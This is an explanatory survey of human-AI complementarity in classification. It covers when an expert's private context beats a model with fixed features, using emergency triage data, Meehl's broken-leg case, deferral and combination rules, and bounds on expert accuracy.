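# Human-AI complementarity in classification: when an expert's private context beats a trained model, and how to find those inputs from the features

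## The setting: a model with fixed features and an expert who knows more

Human-AI complementarity means that a human and a model together do better than either does alone. In classification, each case gets one of a few labels, such as "will need urgent treatment" or "will not". A classifier learns from past cases and labels each new one using a fixed list of inputs. A human expert can usually read the same list and may also know things it leaves out.

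*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) studies an example from emergency medicine, using data on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. A physician had to decide whether to admit or discharge each patient. Hospitals can screen such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting, and scores one of the blood tests differently for men and women. The total runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow discharge at 0 or 1. The score doesn't include the use of blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. The electronic record may not mention them either if the patient has had little contact with the health system, but a physician at the bedside can ask the patient about them.

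Four variables describe this situation. X is the features, the recorded inputs to the model, which here are the nine items behind the score. U is private context, sometimes called side information, which the expert has but the features do not contain, such as the patient's answer about blood thinners. Y is the outcome to be predicted. Alur and colleagues set it to 1 if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back to hospital within 30 days. M is the expert's answer, here the physician's decision to admit or discharge, read as a forecast of Y. M may reflect U, but it may equally reflect X alone or a habit.

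### What a trained classifier estimates

A model that minimises squared error on enough data approaches E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among all cases with features x. When Y is either 0 or 1, this average is p(x), the share of those cases in which the event happens. Because the model must give all cases with the same features the same label, its best choice is the more common outcome, which is correct for a share max(p(x), 1 − p(x)) of them. More data or a larger model can bring a classifier up to this limit, but only a new feature can raise the limit.

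Accuracy at x is the share of correct answers among cases with features x. Average accuracy is the mean of these shares, weighted by how often each x occurs. An expert can be less accurate than the model on average and still be more accurate at some values of x.

Suppose 100 patients have identical features x, and 30 of them will have an adverse outcome (the figures are invented). The model's best label for all 100 is "no adverse outcome", so its accuracy at x is 70%. Suppose also that 25 of the patients are on blood thinners, and that 20 of those 25 will have an adverse outcome, compared with 10 of the other 75. Someone who knew this and used it perfectly would predict an adverse outcome for the 25 and none for the other 75, and would be right for 85 patients. The 15-percentage-point difference in accuracy is the value of context at x.

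### Clinical and statistical prediction

The question is older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether clinicians or simple formulas make better forecasts about people. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts that Meehl had to argue that this was a real problem. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Allport was right that p(x) describes a group and that something outside the features may set one member apart, but this helps a clinician only if they know what that something is.

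Meehl's own illustration became known as the broken-leg case. A formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always does. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, even though a broken leg is enough to keep him at home.

By 1954, however, about 20 studies had compared formulas with clinicians, and Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured statistical prediction. In *Science* in 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that formulas had equalled or beaten clinicians in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons. Even clinicians who had interviews as well as test scores failed to beat formulas that used the scores alone. Clinicians who were free to depart from a formula also tended to identify too many broken-leg exceptions.

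In a later chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) use "clinical" and "statistical" to name two ways of combining data, whatever its source. A formula can take a nurse's impression as an input if somebody writes it down. The line between X and U therefore depends on what the hospital records. If the hospital adds a box for blood thinners to its form, they move from U to X.

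### How an expert can know more and still do worse

The earlier pattern also appears in the triage data. Alur and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it admitted a patient who had an adverse outcome or discharged one who did not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who are admitted under a rule, and specificity is the share of patients without one who are discharged under it.

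| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 is right far more often than the physicians. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same patients, notes that this rule also sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome, while guidelines recommend a sensitivity of at least 99%. Of the score rules in the table, only the one with the lowest threshold matches the physicians' sensitivity, and the physicians have slightly higher specificity than that rule. The large gap in accuracy thus depends on treating a missed bleed and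 an unnecessary admission as equally bad, which physicians do not do.

This kind of caution can make an expert less accurate than the model even when her decisions still reflect private context. In the example of the 100 invented patients, the physician might admit all 25 who take blood thinners and, to be safe, 45 of the other 75, chosen more or less at random. She would be right about 52 of the 100, well below the model's 70. But the model rated every patient's risk of doing badly at 30%, while 37% of the patients she admits do badly, compared with 13% of those she sends home. Her decisions therefore separate patients whom no function of X could separate.

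Inconsistency has the same effect. Alur and colleagues show this with a small example in which Y = X + U + noise, where all the terms are independent and average zero. A model that sees only X does best by predicting X. The expert sees both X and U but answers crudely, with sign(X) + sign(U) plus some noise of her own, where each sign is +1 or −1. For some ordinary distributions the model is much more accurate than the expert, even though her answer contains sign(U), which the model can never recover. The model can also outperform an expert who knows nothing of U and answers with sign(X) plus noise, so we can't tell whether an expert uses U from the fact that she is less accurate than the model.

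The remaining reason is that U may rarely change the right answer. If it does so in one case in fifty, an expert who uses it perfectly gains two percentage points of accuracy, but small lapses of attention in the other forty-nine can easily reduce accuracy by more than that.

### Complementarity, deferral and combination

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal definition. Let L be the average error on a set of cases. Complementarity holds on that set if L(team) < min{L(human), L(model)}. A physician who improves with a model's help but still does worse than the model alone does not meet this standard. A poor human and a poor model can meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues also stress that the measure requires the true outcomes, so it can be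 used to grade a team afterwards but doesn't help someone who must decide now whom to believe.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that combinations did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the human and the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the work, combining them was more likely to help on tasks where humans already outperformed the AI. But the overall average is weak evidence about the value of the human's private context, U. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, had already criticized many experiments for putting untrained crowdworkers on expert tasks or for giving the human no information that the model lacked, which leaves U empty.

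Theory suggests that whether a human and an AI do better together depends a good deal on how much their information overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper, models a human who uses the AI's signal imperfectly. The pair can then beat both members only if the AI is good enough to help the human but not good enough to replace them, and this range narrows as the overlap grows. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that if the AI tends to err where the human does not, a decision maker can guarantee some improvement even without knowing exactly how good each source is.

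There are two basic ways to build the team. A deferral rule uses the features to assign each case to either the model or the expert. For example, patients with a score of 0 or 1 go home based on the model's prediction, and the physician decides about everyone else. A combination uses both answers on the same case. For example, if the model estimates a 30% risk and the physician says "admit", the estimate rises to 37%.

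Rastogi and colleagues describe both deferral and combination with one formula. The joint decision is a weighted average of the human's decision and the model's, with weights that add up to 1 and may differ from case to case. Under deferral, each weight is 0 or 1. For example, if the human's weights on four cases are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the human decides only the last two. Under combination, the weights lie between 0 and 1, for instance 0.3 for the human on every case.

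A deferral rule uses only x, so it must choose a source before anyone has heard about the blood thinners, and at each x it can do no better than the more accurate of the two sources. A combination gets information about U through M and can improve on both sources, but it needs the expert's answer on every case. Even then, the predicted labels may not change. In the invented example, both revised risks, 37% and 13%, stay below one half, so a rule that picks the more likely outcome still predicts "no adverse outcome" for everybody. The probability estimate does improve, with its mean squared error falling from 0.210 to 0.198, which is useful to a hospital that admits patients at a risk of, say, 20%.

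A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues gives a rough idea of when each design suits. The outcome depended equally on ten features. The human and the model, each represented by a linear regression, shared some of the features and split the rest evenly. The best weights tended to mix the two predictions on each case when the human and the model had no features in common, and moved towards choosing one or the other when they shared eight. Rastogi and colleagues computed these weights on the test cases, so the gains are an upper bound for a real team, which would have to find its weights some other way.

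### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The expert has extra information if M still helps to predict Y among cases with the same X. This can be true even if the expert is not accurate. It was true in the triage data, where physicians could distinguish between patients whose nine recorded items were identical. A statistical test on recorded decisions and outcomes can settle the question, as long as the decision does not itself change the outcome. Experiments that give the context to some experts and withhold it from others test this more directly. A weaker test compares the expert with a particular class of models, but a positive result is harder to interpret. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) note in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that the expert may know something outside X, or may be using X in a way that the models in the class cannot.

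Testing whether the expert is more accurate than the model, on average or within a group, requires comparing them on the same cases. The comparison needs an outcome for every case, which deployed systems often lack. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The triage study largely avoided this problem because the hospitals could see which discharged patients returned, and because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure.

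Predicting where the expert will do better is harder. Theory can set limits on what the features reveal, but in practice one has to fix a rule on one set of cases and test it on new ones. Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the triage patients by the nine inputs to the score and got 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Pooled together, the groups suggest that the physicians add something, but most are too small to judge individually, and among so many some will favour the physician by chance. Coarser groups can help. In a chest X-ray task where the algorithms did at least as well as the humans on average, Alur, Raghavan and Shah found that human judgment improved the algorithm's predictions on a subset of nearly 30% of patients that could be identified in advance.

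## Theory: when private context makes the expert more accurate

### The expert's advantage in three terms

The expert's advantage at x is her accuracy at x minus the model's. Two ideal predictors help explain it. The first uses only the features x and always gives the most likely label. Its accuracy at x is max P(y|x), where the maximum is over labels y. With two labels, this is the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). The second also uses the private context U and gives the most likely label for each context at x. Its accuracy at x is E[max P(y|x,U)], where E averages over the contexts that occur at x, weighted by how often each occurs there.

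The model can at best match the ideal predictor without context, and the expert can at best match the one with it. It follows that

expert's accuracy − model's accuracy = value of context + model's shortfall − expert's shortfall

with these definitions, all at the same x:

- value of context = E[max P(y|x,U)] − max P(y|x)
- model's shortfall = max P(y|x) − model's accuracy
- expert's shortfall = E[max P(y|x,U)] − expert's accuracy

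None of these is negative as long as U includes everything relevant that the expert knows beyond X. The expert is more accurate at x exactly when the value of context and the model's shortfall together exceed her own shortfall.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the value of context, defining the value of a signal as the best expected payoff anyone could get with it minus the best they could get without it. If a right answer pays 1 and a wrong answer 0, and we look only at cases with features x, this becomes the definition above. Like both shortfalls here, the paper compares decision makers with the best result their information allowed at the time, because no physician can foresee an outcome that nothing she knew pointed to.

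### What training can change

The model's shortfall has two sources, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes as gaps between three predictors: the best predictor that uses X, the best one in the developer's chosen class of models, and the learned model. The first gap exists if the class excludes the best predictor, for instance because it contains only straight-line relationships. The second can arise because the model is learned from a limited sample. The developer can narrow the first gap with a richer class and the second with more data. With large neural networks the choice of class now hardly matters, but the second gap can stay wide where data are sparse. An expert may therefore beat a model on rare inputs without any private context, and lose this advantage when the developer collects more cases.

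With two labels, the model's shortfall at x is zero if it predicts the likelier label. Otherwise, the shortfall is the difference between the two labels' probabilities, which is 0.90 when the likelier label has a 95% probability and 0.10 when it has a 55% probability. A badly trained model's shortfall can therefore be largest on inputs where the right label is nearly certain.

Training can also reduce the expert's shortfall, through practice and feedback on past cases. But the value of context depends only on the joint distribution of X, U and Y in the population, so training either party doesn't change it. Adding U to the features does change it, but as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out, an extra feature also makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more data. When a hospital adds the box for blood thinners to its form, what used to be value of context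 becomes the model's shortfall until the model has enough new cases to learn how the box relates to Y.

### Why the value of context is never negative, and its ceiling

Let y* be the most likely label at x. Someone who learns the context can always ignore it and answer y*. In any context u, the most likely label is at least as probable as y*, so max P(y|x,u) ≥ P(y*|x,u). Averaged over the contexts, the right-hand side becomes P(y*|x), the accuracy of the ideal predictor without context, so the value of context is never negative. It is zero when y* remains a best answer in every context that occurs at x.

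Because no probability exceeds 1, the value of context at x is at most 1 − max P(y|x). It reaches this ceiling only if U completely determines the outcome there. With two labels, the ceiling is highest, at 0.5, where the features make both labels equally likely. Where the features make one label 95% certain, the ceiling is 0.05. Records of X and Y are enough to estimate the ceiling, but not the value itself.

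These results hold on average over U, but in a particular case the context can leave the expert less sure than before. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the example of a property that seems almost certain not to sell. Learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance of a sale closer to 50%. The sale is now harder for the seller's agent to predict, but she was overconfident before.

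### An expert who sometimes misreads the context

Suppose that at x the outcome is positive with probability 0.6. Half of the cases at x have a context in which the probability is 0.9, and the other half have one in which it is 0.3. The model predicts "positive" every time, so its accuracy is 0.6. An expert who reads the context perfectly will predict "positive" in the first half, where she is right 90% of the time, and "negative" in the second, where she is right 70% of the time. Her accuracy is 0.8, so the value of context is 0.2, half of its ceiling of 0.4.

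The expert may also mistake one context for the other, with probability e. If the true probability of a positive is 0.9 and she misreads the context, she answers "negative" and her chance of being right drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If the true probability is 0.3 and she misreads the context, she answers "positive" and her chance drops from 0.7 to 0.3. A misreading lowers her accuracy by 0.6 on average, so her overall accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6e. She beats the model only if e is below one third. At e = 0.2 her accuracy is 0.68. At e = 0.5 her reading carries no information about the context, and her accuracy is 0.5.

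One third is also the error rate above which the expert should stop acting on her reading of the context. When she reads the context as the less favourable one, the outcome is positive with probability 0.3 + 0.6e. This exceeds one half when e > 1/3, so "positive" is then the better answer whatever she reads. An expert who knew her error rate would then always answer "positive" and tie with the model. When e is between one third and one half, her reading still contains some information about Y, but not enough to change the best answer.

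In this example, the expert overrides the model whenever she answers "negative", and the override is right with probability 0.7 − 0.6e. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of the same condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. They represent Meehl's broken-leg case as a probability above zero that the human is right where the algorithm is wrong, which alone does not make the pair more accurate than the algorithm. When the algorithm is the more accurate of the two and the final decision follows any answer they agree on, the pair is more accurate than either member if and only if the human's overrides are right more than half the time.

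Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw one from a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the unaided clinicians and the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. Radiologists reading knee scans kept their answer in 440 disagreements and were right in 202 (46%). Endoscopists classifying bowel lesions did so in 1,205 and were right in 954 (79%), and their final decisions were more accurate than either they or the AI alone. The clinicians worked from scans, heart traces and video clips without seeing the patient, so the studies measure how well they settled disagreements with the AI but provide little evidence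 about the value of bedside knowledge.

### Context that changes no answer

For contrast, take an input x where the outcome is positive with probability 0.95. Suppose the expert also sees which of two equally likely contexts applies, and the probability is 0.99 in one and 0.91 in the other. The context is informative, since a negative outcome is nine times as likely in the second as in the first. But "positive" is still the best answer in both, so an expert who uses the context perfectly scores (0.99 + 0.91)/2 = 0.95, the same as the model, and the value of context is zero. If she instead takes the second context as a reason to override the model and answers "negative" there, her accuracy at x falls to (0.99 + 0.09)/2 = 0.54.

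Whether the context has zero value depends on the payoff. A surgeon who operates only when she is at least 93% sure would decide differently with the context, as would the hospital that admits patients at a risk of 20%. For them, the context has positive value by the definition that Guo and colleagues use.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a medical example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease. A physician and an AI system work from separate evidence, and each flags 70% of the people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. The chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5% if one of them flags the patient and we don't know the other's judgment, and 83.1% if both flag the patient.

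We can treat the AI's flag as the only feature and the physician's flag as the private context. Among patients whom the AI flags, the best answer without the physician is "healthy". The physician flags about 5.5% of these patients, and changing the answer to "sick" for them raises accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points, out of a possible 6.5. Among patients whom the AI does not flag, the chance of disease is only about 2% even when the physician flags them. The best answer is still "healthy", so her evidence, though equally good, does not raise accuracy for this group.

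### A few well-chosen facts against many fixed ones

Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, study how much we should expect context to be worth. In their model, a patient can choose between an algorithm with a long, fixed list of inputs and a doctor who learns fewer facts but can ask different patients about different things. A set of yes-or-no facts describes each patient and determines how ill the patient is. Both evaluators see the standard facts, such as symptoms and test results. The algorithm also sees a large share of the remaining facts, while the doctor sees a small share. Both draw the correct statistical conclusion from what they see. Iakovlev and Liang favour the doctor by assuming that the doctor's conversation with a patient always reveals the facts that benefit that patient most.

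They use "value of context" for the patient's gain from these facts, compared with an evaluation based on the standard facts alone. The value of context at x is different because it measures correct answers, and its baseline is everything the model sees. The patient's gain can be large. Suppose a patient is very ill if two particular facts match and well if they differ. Knowing only one of the facts doesn't help a doctor diagnose the patient, but one question about the other is then enough.

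The main result is that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of non-standard facts grows, if patients don't know which of these facts matter or in which direction. This assumes that relabelling the facts, or swapping "yes" and "no", doesn't change the patient's beliefs, and that the outcome doesn't become more predictable overall as the number of facts grows.

In an invented example with 20 non-standard facts, a doctor who can learn up to two of them has 211 possible selections. But a doctor who knows two facts must still average over the 262,144 possible combinations of the other 18. If the severity for each combination is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, even the most favourable of the 211 estimates will usually lie within about 0.002 of the estimate without any extra facts. As the number of facts grows, the number of selections grows very fast, but the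 differences between the estimates shrink even faster.

It follows that a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts. If the doctor sees 10% of them and the algorithm 90%, then under a mild condition on the patient's preferences, this holds for 14 or more facts. With 14 facts, the doctor learns one and the algorithm twelve. Someone who dislikes risk and whose pay depends on the evaluation should instead prefer the human, for a reason unrelated to accuracy, which is that an evaluator who knows less will give an estimate closer to the average.

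The assumption of ignorance is strong, and Iakovlev and Liang show that without it the value of context can remain large. This can happen if only a few facts matter and the doctor can ask about all of them, or if the patient knows what a fact implies. Their example of the second case is someone who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and is now seeing a doctor about a possible thyroid condition. Blood thinners and broken legs fit this case too, since everyone involved knows their effects in advance. The model also leaves out human error and any information that the algorithm could not obtain. It gives good reason to doubt that a general conversation will beat a long list of features, but it does not cover an expert who knows what to ask and hears an answer that the record lacks.

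### Overlapping information and double counting

An expert who reads the model's prediction before she answers has to work out how much of its information is new to her. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this with a pool of independent cues, each equal to the true value of some quantity plus random noise. The human and the AI each average the cues they have. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has, so it ranges from 0, when all of the AI's information is new to her, to 1, when none of it is.

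The paper's first theorem splits the benefit of AI assistance into two parts:

reduction in the human's expected loss = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

The marginal value is the most that someone with the expert's knowledge could gain from the AI's estimate. It is never negative, because she could ignore the estimate. The penalty measures how far her actual decisions fall short of the best use of both her knowledge and the estimate. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, she does worse with the AI than without it. In the three-term account, this penalty is part of the expert's shortfall.

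The kind of misuse that the paper studies is correlation neglect. The human treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own and so counts the shared cues twice, as some radiologists appear to do. The paper derives her expected squared error. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. Write τ_H for the human's precision, τ_A for the AI's, τ_0 for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, and T for the sum of all three. Her error is then

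1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first part is the error she would have if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra error the overlap causes, which is zero if λ is zero.

To see the effect, set λ to 0.6 and both τ_H and τ_0 to 1. The paper's formulas then give these expected squared errors, where lower is better:

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, counting shared cues twice | Human with AI, best possible use |
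|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the human slightly less accurate, even though its estimate contains information she doesn't have. The AI that matches her accuracy helps her, and the pair is more accurate than either alone. The strongest AI is more accurate alone than with her. If the two estimates were combined optimally, the pair would be more accurate than either alone in every row.

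In general, if less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the human's, even a weak AI helps someone who double counts. If the overlap λ is more than half, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1). In this example that threshold is 0.4, and the AI alone becomes the better choice at a precision of about 1.2. If λ is above 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which is 0.75 here, this human and the AI together can't beat both the human alone and the AI alone at any level of AI precision.

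The paper also argues that λ should stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as they draw more cues from the same pool. In that case, a human who keeps double counting will eventually do worse than the AI alone, even if she has some cues it lacks. New sensors, or a physician who spends more time on things the AI cannot observe, would change the overlap.

These thresholds are exact only for squared error and normally distributed noise. The split into marginal value and penalty also holds for some other losses, including the log loss that developers often use to train classifiers, but not for accuracy. The human in the model knows exactly how precise each source is, so she makes only one mistake. λ is an average over a whole domain, so we can't use it to choose which inputs to hand to the expert. The paper leaves measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

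### Errors that do not coincide

Byun and Wilder drop the assumption that the human knows how good the AI is. Their example is a scientist choosing which experiments to run. She can ask a language model for as many forecasts as she likes and compare them with her own, but each check against reality requires an experiment. She knows how her forecasts relate to the model's and how accurate her own are, but not how accurate the model's are. Byun and Wilder ask whether she can find a rule that uses the model's forecasts and does at least as well as her own judgment for every model accuracy she considers possible, and better for at least one.

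If the expert knew the model's accuracy, she could use any information in its forecasts beyond her own to improve hers. If she doesn't know it, she can still improve her forecasts as long as the model's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She subtracts from each model forecast the part she could have predicted from her own, then adds a small multiple of the remainder to her forecast. The multiple is small enough to be safe even if the model's relationship with the truth is only at that minimum.

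The guarantee may survive some positive correlation, but on unflattering terms. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that the scientist considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the two sets of errors. A safe improvement of this kind exists only if

γ < δ × (variance of the human's errors ÷ total variance of the human's forecasts)

If δ is 0.4 and errors make up half of the variance in her forecasts, γ must be below 0.2. If errors make up only a tenth, γ must be below 0.04. The limit on shared error is therefore lower when the human is more accurate. Byun and Wilder find similar conditions for yes-or-no decisions to invest in a project. They also extend the result for uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors to noise that is not normally distributed.

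Private context tends to make the expert and the model err on different cases, because the expert can get right some of the cases that the model gets wrong for lack of U. In the example with a probability of 0.6, the model is wrong in 40% of cases and the perfect expert in 20%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 8% of cases, but both are wrong in only 5%. This count shows how context can make mistakes coincide less often, though it is not the covariance that Byun and Wilder use.

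In their own data, errors mostly did coincide. They compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They then prompted the models, for instance, to correct likely human errors or to reason against the obvious answer. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only one made the correlation negative, which was prompting the models to reason against the obvious answer on the survey experiments. Combining the human and model forecasts in that case reduced the squared error from 0.00524, the best achievable with the human forecasts alone, to 0.00490.

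The forecasters and the models probably relied on mostly the same public information, so the high correlation on ForecastBench may not hold for a physician who has just spoken to the patient. The guarantee also concerns average performance over all cases. A physician whose errors are, overall, unrelated to the model's may still share its mistakes on one group of patients and correct them on another.

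## Theory: what the features can reveal about where the expert is better

To send a group of patients to the physician, a hospital first has to identify them from their features, before anyone has spoken to them. How well it can do this depends on what it has recorded and whether the records belong to the same patients. The example is again the input x where 60% of outcomes are positive, with 90% positive in one context and 30% in the other. The two contexts are equally common, and the hospital never sees which one applies. The model always answers "positive" at x and scores 60%, while an expert who reads the context perfectly scores 80%.

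### Features and outcomes only

The hospital knows from records of X and Y that 60% of outcomes at x are positive. As explained in the previous section, this limits the value of context to at most 0.4 but does not determine what the value is.

Pure chance would explain such records. If every patient at x has the same 60% risk, no extra knowledge helps and the value of context is zero. A hidden condition that 60% of the patients have and that always causes the outcome would explain the records equally well. An expert who could see it would never be wrong, and the value of context would be 0.4. The contexts in the example lie in between, with a value of 0.2. Under each explanation, 60 of every 100 cases would be positive, so collecting more cases can't distinguish them.

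Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem with X-rays in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scan may be truly ambiguous, or it may belong to a mixture of clear cases that the model cannot separate. With one label per scan, both situations produce identical data. A second, independent label for each scan would distinguish the two situations, because the labels would match half the time for ambiguous scans and every time for clear ones. In the 0.6 example, two independent outcomes for the same patient would match 52% of the time under pure chance, 70% of the time with the contexts of 0.9 and 0.3, and always with the hidden condition. But Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a health outcome happens only once per patient.

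When a second label is available, for instance from another annotator judging the same image, it can guide decisions. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic et al., 2026) uses repeated labels to split a model's expected loss into a part that a better predictor could remove and a part that no predictor could. The system keeps the model's answer when the total loss is low, passes the case to a stronger source when the removable part is large, and abstains when the irremovable part is large. It assumes that the stronger source is better everywhere, which is reasonable for a large model backing up a small one but not for a physician. Even if the hospital learned that context matters a lot at x, it would still not know whether its physicians have that context or read it correctly.

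The popular rule of deferring whenever the model is unsure also has this problem. Suppose that at another input, equally common, 60% of outcomes are also positive, but the outcome is pure chance and the expert is right only half the time. The model is 60% confident at both inputs, so a rule based only on confidence must treat them alike. It gets 65% of the cases right if it defers on both and 60% if it defers on neither. A rule that could distinguish the inputs would defer only on the first and get 70% right. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, make the general point that uncertainty about the label is a reason to defer only if the expert can resolve it.

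### Expert answers and outcomes from different cases

Suppose the hospital also has a file of the expert's answers, but for different patients from those whose outcomes it knows. Both files are random samples of patients with features x. In the outcome file, 60% of outcomes are positive, and in the other, the expert answers "positive" half the time. To work out how often she is right, the hospital would need to know which answers go with which outcomes.

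Let a be the share of cases in which the answer and the outcome are both positive. It can't be more than 0.5, the share of positive answers. It can't be less than 0.1 either, because shares of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1 and so must overlap by at least 0.1. The share in which both are negative is then a − 0.1, which makes the expert's accuracy 2a − 0.1. Her accuracy could therefore lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. For 100 cases, the possibilities include these:

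| Expert | Both positive | Answer positive, outcome negative | Answer negative, outcome positive | Both negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as possible | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 90% |
| Reads the context perfectly | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| As inaccurate as possible | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10% |

Statisticians call such limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If p is the share of positive outcomes at x and q the share of positive answers, the bounds on accuracy are

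|p + q − 1| ≤ P(M = Y | x) ≤ 1 − |p − q|

and no narrower range follows from p and q alone.

An expert can give different answers to patients with the same features without using any private context about them. The coin tosser's answers vary just as much. Alur and colleagues mention a study of judges in Louisiana who gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. The football results affected the sentences and were not among the features of the case, but they had nothing to do with the defendant.

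The two overall rates can prove that an expert is worse than the best model at x, but not that she is better, because the lower bound on her accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In the hospital example, if the expert answered "positive" for only 10% of the cases at x, her accuracy could be at most 0.5, so we would know that she does worse there than the model. The same is true whenever q is below 0.2.

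*Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) shows that incomplete records can sometimes narrow the range given by the two rates, even when no record contains both the expert's answer and the outcome. Suppose the hospital knows from other sources that 60% of outcomes and 50% of answers at x are positive. Its files contain only the outcome for half of the patients and only the answer for the other half. In the first half, 90% of outcomes are positive, so 30% of outcomes in the second half must be positive. In the second half, 10% of answers are positive, so 90% of answers in the first half must be positive. The bounds then put the expert's accuracy between 0.8 and 1 in the first half and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the second. Her overall accuracy is therefore between 0.7 and 0.9, which is higher than the model's.

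This works only because whatever determined which item went on file was also related to the outcome. If the item had been chosen at random, both halves would have had the same rates and the range would still be 0.1 to 0.9. The method also needs accurate overall rates from an outside source, and these will rarely exist for expert answers at a particular x.

### Why it does not help if each side knows its own reliability

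Suppose an expert gives a probability instead of just a label, and both she and the model are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the cases each rates at 30% turn out positive. Following whichever of them is more confident can still be less accurate than following either one alone. This follows from a theorem that Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. It covers every fixed rule that turns the two calibrated probabilities into a label. If such a rule is always at least as accurate as the worse of the two sources, it must in effect follow the same source every time. The one real exception is that it can switch to the other source when that source is completely certain.

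A rule that follows the more confident source can fail even when both sources are calibrated, because calibration holds only on average over the cases that get the same rating, and the other source's prediction can split those cases into groups with different true rates. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of a positive outcome for 100 patients at x and 15% for 100 patients at another input, and both predictions match the true rates. The expert rates all the patients at the other input at 30%, along with 50 patients at x whom she picks at random. She rates the remaining 50 at 60%. She is perfectly calibrated, since 45 of the 150 patients she rates at 30% have a positive outcome, as do 30 of the 50 she rates at 60%. But for the 50 patients at x whom she rates at 30%, her rating is further from one half than the model's 60%, so the rule predicts a negative outcome for all of them and is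 wrong for 30.

Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either independent errors or data on how often each combination of human prediction, model prediction and outcome occurs. Nobody can ensure that a human and a model err independently when they look at the same patient.

### Features, answer and outcome for the same cases

Linked records contain the features, the expert's answer and the outcome for each case, so an analyst can add a column with a 1 where the expert was right and a 0 where she was wrong. The average of this column among cases with features x is her accuracy at x, P(M = Y | x), which the analyst can estimate by regressing the column on X, as with any other yes-or-no outcome. In the example, the column averages 0.8 for the expert who reads the context perfectly and 0.5 for the coin tosser.

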